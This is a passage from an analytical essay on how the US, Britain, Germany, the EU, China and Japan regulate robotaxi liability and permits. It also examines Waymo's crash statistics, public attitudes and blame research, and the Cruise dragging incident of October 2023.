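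Morrison also announced in July that NHTSA will ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car should have, and then develop tests for them. He wants the tests to be objective, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its car meets the requirements. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

This federal plan comes closest to addressing Stilgoe's second concern, that somebody should find out why a machine fails and stop it from failing again. It also departs from NHTSA's existing standards, which deal with parts such as brakes and lights. A good test could make every company deal with a hazard like the parked vans, including companies that have never been sued. But a company could also train its software to pass the test and neglect whatever the test left out.

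Lawsuits are the usual remedy for dangers that a safety test leaves out, so the timing of the two reforms matters. If Congress adopted the shield in the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act* and NHTSA then set a standard for driving near pedestrians, a company whose car passed could block a claim that the car should have slowed down more. Each test NHTSA added would extend the shield, so a weak test would do more harm than no test.

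### California, Texas and New Jersey

California requires two permits for a robotaxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cities can comment on applications but cannot veto them. The state also requires a company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

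California police had long been unable to ticket a car with nobody at the wheel, because the state's traffic laws were written for drivers. Since July 2026, under a 2024 law called Assembly Bill 1777, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the company has to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Either penalty could cost a large company far more than a ticket, but only if the department acts on the notices.

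Under the same law, companies must keep a telephone line open for police and firefighters in emergencies, and must order their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an official message. In October 2026, Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a new state rule penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The penalty is aimed at companies that fail to move their cars, and does little about the more common delay of a few minutes.

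A federal bill from Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would apply similar duties nationwide. It would require standard emergency procedures, a 24-hour hotline and a way for officials to electronically block the cars from an emergency zone. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), Waymo supports the bill, and San Francisco's fire chief said that much of it was already in place there. The bill would therefore have the most effect on Waymo's competitors and on cities with less experience of robotaxis.

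Texas has been friendlier to companies. A 2017 law treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator for traffic offences, and barred cities from regulating the cars. The state had no way to stop a bad operator until Senate Bill 2807 took effect in late May 2026. Companies must now get an authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, though cities still cannot keep the cars out. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the department can amend, suspend, restrict or revoke the authorisation, and that members of the public can file complaints on its website.

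New Jersey's proposed Senate Bill 1677 would require any company running driverless cars in the state to fit them with cameras and two other kinds of sensor, in practice radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla uses only cameras, so it would have to change its cars or stay out of the state. Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, reports that a Senate committee adopted this version in May and that a nearly identical bill is pending in New York.

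The argument for the bill is that a second or third sensor may detect a pedestrian when glare or darkness prevents a camera from doing so. But the bill would bar a camera-only car with an excellent record and allow a car with three kinds of sensor and poor software. NHTSA, by contrast, is moving from requiring particular parts to requiring performance. The SELF DRIVE Act might also override the New Jersey rule, since a company could argue that the rule partly bans cars that have a safety case.

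State regulators also face pressure from the other side. In August the union Teamsters California sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over new regulations. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) places the case within a wider dispute about driverless trucks. A company with a permit may therefore still have to wait for a court ruling.

### Britain

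Britain has gone further than the United States in deciding who pays. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage in an accident "caused by" an insured car that was driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. Some public bodies are allowed to run vehicles without insurance, in which case the owner pays. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame.

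The act does not define "caused". If the man between the vans stepped out so late that no car could have avoided him, the insurer might argue that he alone caused the accident. The rule therefore removes most of the dispute about software, but the parties may still disagree about who caused the collision.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with safety and punishment. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A car slightly better than the average driver could fail this standard, as it could Koopman and Widen's test, even if it passed the 10% mark in RAND's model. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users, businesses and the cause of road safety before they settle the principles.

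For each authorised car, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. If nobody inside the car could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The government can fine either company, order it to put things right, or withdraw its authorisation or licence. A company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Specialist inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame.

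The act's best-known protection covers a person, the "user-in-charge", who sits where they could control the car but leaves the driving to the software. That person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car properly signals them to. The protection applies only if the government has authorised the car to drive itself, so it would not have covered Rafaela Vasquez in Uber's test car and would not cover a test driver today.

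The immunity does not apply to robotaxi companies, and their passengers don't need it because they are not driving. But when a robotaxi runs a red light, no driver commits the offence, so the company answers to a regulator instead of a criminal court. Whether this protects the company depends on how large the fines are and how often the regulator imposes them, and there is no record yet to judge by.

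In June 2025 the British government said it would bring forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026 and put the full act into effect in the second half of 2027. The permit scheme for passenger services is separate from full authorisation. Services that resemble taxis need the consent of the local licensing authority, so Transport for London can refuse them in London. Texas has abolished this kind of local veto.

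### Germany and the European Union

In Germany, a crash victim's first claim is against the car's keeper, usually its owner. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must pay for death, injury or property damage that arises from the car's operation, even if no one was careless. The only general exception is for events wholly outside normal traffic, such as a natural disaster. This rule is far older than self-driving cars, so the victim of a robotaxi crash has much the same claim as the victim of an ordinary car crash and can bring it directly against the keeper's insurer. A careless pedestrian may receive less compensation.

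In return, the keeper's liability without fault is capped at €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if the car was driving itself. A victim who needs more has to prove fault or a product defect. The cap does protect keepers, but it would affect few cases involving one pedestrian, and the higher limit gives victims of self-driving cars more protection than victims of human drivers get.

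In 2021, Germany added rules for cars without drivers. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will run. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. The keeper, the manufacturer and the supervisor have separate legal duties. This keeps a human responsible if there is a crash, but it could turn the supervisor into the sort of moral crumple zone that Elish described. The law reduces that danger by requiring the keeper's insurance to cover the supervisor.

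The keeper's insurer may then want its money back from the manufacturer, and here European law is about to change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have to adopt matching national laws by that date. Four changes bear directly on self-driving cars:

- Software counts as a product, whether a company installs it in the car or supplies it later.
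- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.
- A manufacturer stays responsible for defects in updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update that safety required.

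Together, these address the complaint that a victim needs expensive experts to find the faulty line of code. Koopman and Widen solve the same problem by letting a jury judge the driving. The European approach still requires a defect but moves some of the burden of proof to the company.

Manufacturers can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A company might use this defence for a rare failure of machine learning, although a member state can remove it for certain products. The directive also lets courts reduce compensation if the victim was careless, but not because a third party contributed to the accident. If a teenager jumps in front of a robotaxi as a joke and a defect in its braking then injures a cyclist, the manufacturer owes the cyclist the full amount but can make its own claim against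 the teenager.

### China and Japan

China has no national liability law written for self-driving cars, so its general Road Traffic Safety Law applies. Under Article 76, compulsory insurance pays first, up to its limits. The motor vehicle's side normally compensates an injured pedestrian for the remaining loss, but pays less if the pedestrian was at fault. If the vehicle's side was not at fault, it pays no more than 10% of that loss. It pays nothing if the pedestrian hit the vehicle deliberately.

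Cities have added more detailed rules. Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, make the owner or manager pay when a car with no driver is responsible for a crash. The owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. The police also deal with the owner or manager over traffic violations. The company running Baidu's Apollo Go service is therefore the first held responsible, much as in Germany.

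National ministries control how the cities open their roads to driverless cars. The Ministry of Transport's 2023 service guidelines allow fully driverless taxis in designated areas if the city government agrees, and require at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. This ratio makes driverless service more expensive, but it also guarantees some human help when a car gets stuck. The officers might still struggle if much of a fleet stopped at once, as Baidu's did in Wuhan.

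Japan, like Germany, relies on an old compensation law. The Automobile Liability Security Act makes whoever operates a car for their own benefit pay for injuries. To avoid paying, that person or company must prove that it took proper care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. A robotaxi company can rarely be sure of proving that its car had no defect. In 2018, a government study group decided to keep this rule for self-driving cars while the technology developed, and to help insurers recover money from manufacturers.

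Since April 2023, a company that wants to run cars without drivers in Japan has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. Before granting one, the commission must ask the mayor of each affected municipality for an opinion and find that the service will improve convenience or welfare for local residents. No other system described here makes local benefit a legal condition. This condition only partly answers the objection that a cyclist bears a risk without getting a ride, because the residents who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. The mayors also have less power than Transport for London, because they can give an opinion but cannot refuse consent.

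### Six systems compared

The table shows rules for a robotaxi with no driver. China's row uses Shenzhen for the rules that vary by city.

| Place | Who pays an injured pedestrian first | Who can be penalised | Who permits operation | What pedestrians owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company or its insurer, if the pedestrian proves carelessness or a defect | The company, through notices and action on its permit | Two state agencies | Care for their own safety; police may stop jaywalkers only when a crash is an immediate danger |
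| Texas | The company or its insurer, if the pedestrian proves carelessness or a defect | The company, through traffic law and its authorisation | One state agency | To yield when crossing outside a crosswalk |
| Britain | The car's insurer | The authorised company and the licensed operator | The national government, with local consent for taxi-like services | Care for their own safety; no general jaywalking offence |
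| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor | A federal authority for the car and a state authority for the area | To watch for traffic and cross by the shortest route |
| China | The compulsory insurer, then the owner or manager | The owner or manager | City authorities under national rules | To use crossings where they exist and not force vehicles to stop |
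| Japan | The operator, through compulsory insurance | The permit holder | The prefecture's public safety commission | Not to cross directly in front of vehicles away from a crosswalk |

Suppose the car drove as well as a careful person, and the court puts 30% of the blame for the $100,000 loss on the man between the vans. In California and Texas he gets nothing unless he can prove a defect or other carelessness by the company. In Germany he could expect about $70,000 without proving either, and in Britain the same if the court accepts that the car caused the accident. In China he gets what compulsory insurance pays and at most a tenth of the rest. In Japan the operator must pay unless it can prove all three parts of its defence.

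If he bears 60% of the blame and the company was careless, he would recover $40,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which denies compensation to anyone more than half at fault. Both states welcome robotaxis, but neither wrote its rule with them in mind.

The systems differ more on payment than on penalties. All of them can act against a company, and most rely on the threat to its permit. They differ most on local power, with Texas giving companies the most protection from local refusal and London the least. The SELF DRIVE Act would make the rest of the United States somewhat more like Texas.

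### People who block or attack the cars

American legislators have shown little interest in the tougher version of Ng's argument. The SELF DRIVE Act places no new duty on pedestrians. California's new penalties and Mullin's bill deal with cars that obstruct people. Someone who smashes a robotaxi's window or sets it on fire commits vandalism or arson under laws that protect any car.

California has relaxed its rules for pedestrians. Since 2023, police there have been able to stop someone for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. A robotaxi that reliably stops for pedestrians might make that danger rarer, and jaywalking in front of one harder to punish.

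Other countries have general laws that could cover deliberate obstruction. In England and Wales, it is an offence to obstruct a highway wilfully without lawful excuse. It is a more serious offence to interfere with a vehicle, or put something in the road, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. German prosecutors can charge people with coercion or dangerous interference in road traffic. Japan's Road Traffic Act forbids sitting, lying or standing in the road in a way that obstructs traffic.

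Article 63 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law comes closest to describing the problem, since it forbids pedestrians from stopping vehicles by force. The usual penalty for a pedestrian's offence is a warning or a fine of 5 to 50 yuan, less than the price of many taxi rides. A larger fine would not make intent easier to prove, because a man who stands in front of a robotaxi for 20 seconds may be baiting it or waiting to see whether it will move.

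## How safe the cars are and how the public judges them

American companies must report their self-driving cars' crashes to NHTSA but not how far the cars drive, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors mostly do not, so nearly everything researchers know about how often robotaxis hurt people is about Waymo.

### Waymo's crash record

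Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By Waymo's count, its cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 for human drivers, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with 65.

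Waymo's researchers applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where they found 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 crashes. Many of the rest were scrapes that a human driver would never report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes judged worth reporting, over about 50 million miles.

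The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is roughly the range of true values that are plausible given the crash counts. Waymo shows its intervals only on charts, so its rows use intervals calculated from its crash counts, treating the human figure as exact.

| Source | Kind of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
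| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Waymo | Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% fewer |
| Waymo | Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer | 74% to 94% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any that a person would report to police | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Involving a pedestrian | 76% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |
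| Teoh and colleagues | Involving a cyclist | 19% more | 62% fewer to 269% more |

The two analyses agree closely on injuries. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian, so their study neither supports nor contradicts Waymo's figures for the people most exposed to the cars, even though the two analyses seem to disagree on cyclists. The claim that Waymo is safer for pedestrians and cyclists still depends on Waymo's own analysis, although the company publishes the data outsiders would need to repeat it.

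Insurance claims offer another check, since a claim usually means that somebody thinks the other side should pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. They were 86% and 90% lower than for drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment. The injury result rests on two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. The insurers' trade association NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on how often claims arise, what causes them and what repairs cost before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

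### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo reaches almost the same percentage for injuries as Teoh and colleagues, but the two use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27.

Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police, and raises the human rate by nearly half to allow for them. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Dense districts have more crashes, and Waymo gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

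The two also count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo includes every alleged injury and gets 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues leave out those too minor to report and get 0.31. It would be unfair to compare Waymo's 0.67 with the lower human rate of 1.27, which leaves out most minor injuries. That comparison would show a reduction of only 47%, so the result depends heavily on counting the same kinds of injuries on both sides. The correction for unreported crashes matters less than critics might expect. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%.

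A second dispute is whether Waymo should have to beat the average driver or a careful one. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either how people drive or how well they could drive, but good data exist only for the first comparison. Waymo has simulated how an alert, sober driver would respond in particular conflicts, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert and sober. The evidence therefore shows that Waymo's cars easily pass RAND's 10% mark, but it doesn't directly show that they meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard or the similar test that Koopman and Widen propose.

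Empty cars also complicate the comparison because they have no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved one. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied one and 66% of those involving a human driver. Jang estimated that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in how often a crash hurt someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%. Empty cars hardly affect the results for pedestrians, who are outside the car.

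Empty miles also add traffic. At California's share of empty miles, Waymo's fleet drives about 1.9 miles for each mile it carries a passenger. If riders would otherwise have driven themselves, multiplying Waymo's injury rate by 1.9 still leaves about 66% fewer injury crashes per mile with a passenger. That reduction is smaller than the headline figure but still large. There may be no benefit for riders who would otherwise have taken a bus or walked.

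Companies write their own crash reports, and this weakness is harder to correct. Jang used a language model to sort the written accounts into crash types, then compared the results with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the companies' accounts. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same written accounts when they judged that Waymo's cars were or might have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The number of crashes is fairly reliable, but outsiders have reason to be more cautious about findings on who caused them.

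### Why deaths are too rare to settle the matter

Supporters of protection usually talk about deaths, the outcome for which the evidence is weakest. Comparing the cars with human drivers on deaths requires the fatal crash rate for human drivers, the fleet's mileage and a count of its fatal crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles. It is twice the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. It is the fairer benchmark for a robotaxi fleet, whose own count includes any fatal crash that one of its cars was in. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would expect:

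271.3 million × 2.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 6 fatal crashes

If crashes happen independently, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet would have none is e^−6, or about 1 in 400, so a clean record would be strong evidence that Waymo's cars kill less often.

Waymo's cars have been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle struck him. There is no good reason to blame the Waymo for either death, but the figure for human drivers also includes blameless ones, so a fair count has to include both. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of two fatal crashes or fewer. For three or fewer the chance is about 15%, and Waymo's category for serious injury or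 death contains about three crashes in total. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real, so counting these two crashes turns a firm conclusion that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers into a tentative one.

More miles will help, but the number needed depends on how safe the cars are. A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles to have a four in five chance of showing that its rate is lower. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take more than four years to reach that total. A fleet with a tenth of the human rate would need about 250 million miles, which Waymo has already driven.

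Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven enough miles. It cites instead a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation and the serious-injury results suggest that deaths will also turn out to be lower, and it would be surprising if they were not. But an advocate who multiplies Waymo's 95% by the national death toll is assuming that reduction in deaths, and that it would hold on rural roads and freeways, which these comparisons leave out.

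### Companies without a crash rate

For other companies, the record consists mostly of crash counts. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and 10 involving Zoox between 2021 and 2024. Neither count means much without mileage. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used the limited mileage data that Cruise and Waymo gave California's regulator and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's in San Francisco. At that stage, Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million.

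Because of the lack of mileage, Jang looked instead at what kinds of crash the cars have. In fairly serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Excluding the dominant company, the ratio was about a seventh, but there were so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly a half. This is mildly reassuring about how the other companies' cars follow traffic, but it can't show whether they crash more or less often than people do.

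IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars in the study were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data would not allow continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. The SELF DRIVE Act would partly do this by requiring quarterly mileage reports. Until companies report their mileage, nobody can tell whether a resident's distrust of a newer operator is unreasonable.

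### How safe people want the cars to be

Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), responded to the IIHS study in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He said people had expected the cars "to be flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him blaming overreaction to single incidents and viral videos.

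Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). They found that people were unwilling to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high, perhaps unrealistically high, safety standards. They traced this to two biases: algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer a person's judgement to a machine's even when the machine does better, and most people's belief that they drive better than average.

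The second bias can make a safer car seem more dangerous. Suppose average drivers have 10 crashes over a long distance and a self-driving car has 5 over the same distance. A woman who believes she would have 4 will see the car as less safe than her own driving, even if she would actually have 10. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found both biases very hard to overcome, and suggested that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

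Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Each person judged whether a given level of traffic risk was acceptable, for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. From the answers, they estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars between five and six times as safe on that measure. This suggests that even a demanding public can sometimes be satisfied, though Liu and colleagues asked about deaths rather than injuries.

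These findings explain reluctance to ride in self-driving cars better than they explain pedestrians' hostility towards them. Someone who overrates her own driving may be reluctant to let a machine replace it. But for a pedestrian, the machine replaces other people's driving. Most people who think they drive better than average presumably have a low opinion of other drivers, so the same bias should make them welcome robotaxis when they are on foot.

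### Who gets the blame

Experiments on blame give different answers depending on whether a human shares the driving.

Edmond Awad and colleagues studied shared control in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some versions the main driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the second driver took over and caused the death. Participants put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other versions the main driver made the mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. With both at fault, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have, leaving more of the blame on the human.

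That result fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone and what happened to Rafaela Vasquez. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would go too easy on faulty software, and suggested that national rules might regulate shared-control cars better than courts would. Their finding does not support the idea that people always blame machines more.

A robotaxi has no human driver to blame for a crash. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues described crashes that were plainly another driver's fault, and varied whether the innocent vehicle was self-driving or driven by a human. Participants held the maker of the self-driving car more liable than either the innocent human driver or the maker of that driver's car.

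De Freitas and colleagues explain the extra blame in two steps. A self-driving car attracts attention because it is unusual, even when it did nothing wrong. People who are paying attention to it then find it easier to imagine how it might have prevented the crash. Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a car crossing on green. Most observers will think only about the red light if a person was driving the second car, but if it was a robotaxi, they may wonder why its sensors did not detect the other car coming. Once they have imagined the robotaxi braking in time, its failure to brake looks like part of the cause.

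This could matter a good deal, since other people cause most of the crashes involving Waymo's cars. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo clearly not the main contributor in 54 of their 64 cases. Even carefully designed software could therefore attract blame for most of its company's crashes, and some of that blame might reach court.

People sometimes have good reason to ask whether a robotaxi could have avoided a crash, even when another driver was at fault. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the second difference could be due to chance. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, against 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Police would usually blame the driver of the moving vehicle, but an observer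 who asks why the robotaxi had stopped there may have noticed something that a finding of fault leaves out. People are biased when they ask this only about the self-driving car, or when they assume it could have avoided the crash because they can imagine a way.

People also seem to apply similar moral rules to both kinds of driver. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, recruited 184 people for a virtual reality experiment in which a car had to endanger one of two groups. Each person saw the scenes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker, with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and chose the more acceptable action. In this and a second study, people judged the two largely alike, though they were keener for the self-driving car to minimise harm. Participants who saw the scene as pedestrians preferred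 the car to endanger its occupants rather than them. The experiment measured which action people approved of, not how much they blamed anyone, but it suggests that the extra blame in De Freitas's experiments comes from where people direct their attention rather than from a separate moral code for machines.

It is less clear whether information would reduce the blame. General safety statistics seem unlikely to help much, since Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan had little effect on their participants. If De Freitas and colleagues are right about the mechanism, details of the particular crash, such as a reconstruction showing that no car could have stopped in time, should work better. Such evidence would help a company only if it was true and people trusted whoever produced it. The British dialogue offers little guidance here because its participants were learning how the law worked, not judging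 a crash.

### What surveys can and cannot show

In a national survey in early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA found that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who would trust one was 13%, up from 9% a year before.

Opinion looks quite different in San Francisco, which has had more experience of robotaxis than almost any other city. GrowSF, a local political group, found in July 2025 that 67% of the city's voters supported robotaxis, up from 44% in September 2023. GrowSF is sympathetic to the technology, which is a reason for caution about the level of support, but less so about the increase if it asked the question the same way both times.

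The two surveys can't establish that people come to like the cars once they live with them. AAA asked drivers whether they would trust a car with their own lives, while GrowSF asked voters whether the cars should be on their streets. Someone can be afraid to ride in a robotaxi and still be glad that other people ride in one instead of driving, so the different questions explain part of the gap between 13% and 67%.

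Even if the questions were identical, there would be other explanations. Companies prefer to launch in places with friendly regulators and many people who like new technology, so residents of those cities might have been more favourable before the first car arrived. It would be better to ask the same question before and after a launch, both in the launch city and in a similar city without robotaxis. Suppose support rose from 40% to 60% in the launch city and from 40% to 50% in the other. The 10-point rise seen in both cities probably reflects national news or a general change in mood, and only the remaining 10 points could come from having the cars on the streets.

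That still would not show why people changed their minds. They may have noticed that robotaxis stop for them at crosswalks, or they may have got used to the cars, as people got used to trains. If good behaviour wins people over, support should fall when the cars start to behave badly, and it should differ between companies in the same city. If familiarity is enough, neither should happen. Researchers could test this where a fleet's behaviour changed suddenly, such as in Wuhan after Apollo Go's cars stalled, or in San Francisco after October 2023.

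### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked hard, but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers the same day. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country that week, and in December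 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the death of Elaine Herzberg were enough in themselves to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes. That may be true of Uber, which lost its permission to test in Arizona within days although the police had the video. For Cruise, it overstates the effect of the crash. Cruise's cars kept running for three weeks after the collision, while officials believed that the robotaxi had hit a woman another driver had knocked into its path. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt, the department had asked the company to halve its fleet but left its permits in place.

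However, the timing does not completely separate the effect of the crash from the effect of concealment. When officials saw the rest of the video, they learned both that Cruise had not told them everything and that its car had done something much worse than they had thought. Dragging a trapped person is a serious software failure, and it might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had described it fully on the first morning. Separating the two effects cleanly would require a case in which a company caused the same harm and disclosed it at once.

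Waymo's case is partly comparable to Cruise's. In January 2026 one of Waymo's cars hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation, but Waymo kept its California permits, and the state approved its expansion that August. This shows that a company doesn't automatically lose its permission to operate when its car hits a vulnerable person. But the child's injuries were much less serious than those of the woman in San Francisco, so the comparison can't prove that Waymo kept its permits because it was open. The most reasonable reading is that a bad crash put Cruise's permits at risk, and that concealment made losing them much more likely and recovery much harder.

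Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that its staff had tried to show officials the full video but had internet trouble, and did not mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but criticised poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to government. They also found that executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

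Cruise's executives worried about the kind of misplaced blame that De Freitas and colleagues measured, and they had some reason to. While defending the company against blame it did not deserve, they failed to disclose the part of the crash for which it was responsible. A law that protected companies from unfair blame might have made the executives less defensive, but it might equally have removed one of the pressures that led to the disclosure of the full video.

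### Whether the public is wrong

The argument for protecting self-driving cars by law is stronger if people misjudge cars with a good safety record. The experiments suggest that people sometimes do, by holding self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers and by blaming the cars for crashes that somebody else caused. If a city bans a fleet with Waymo's injury record because of one such crash, its residents will probably suffer more injuries.

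The argument for making self-driving cars acceptable first is stronger if people's distrust depends on how companies behave. Cruise lost its permits after a dangerous failure and a misleading account of it. Less than two years later, support for robotaxis in San Francisco was well above its earlier level, which would be hard to explain if people had condemned the whole technology for Cruise's conduct. They may have distinguished between operators, but the surveys did not ask about companies separately.

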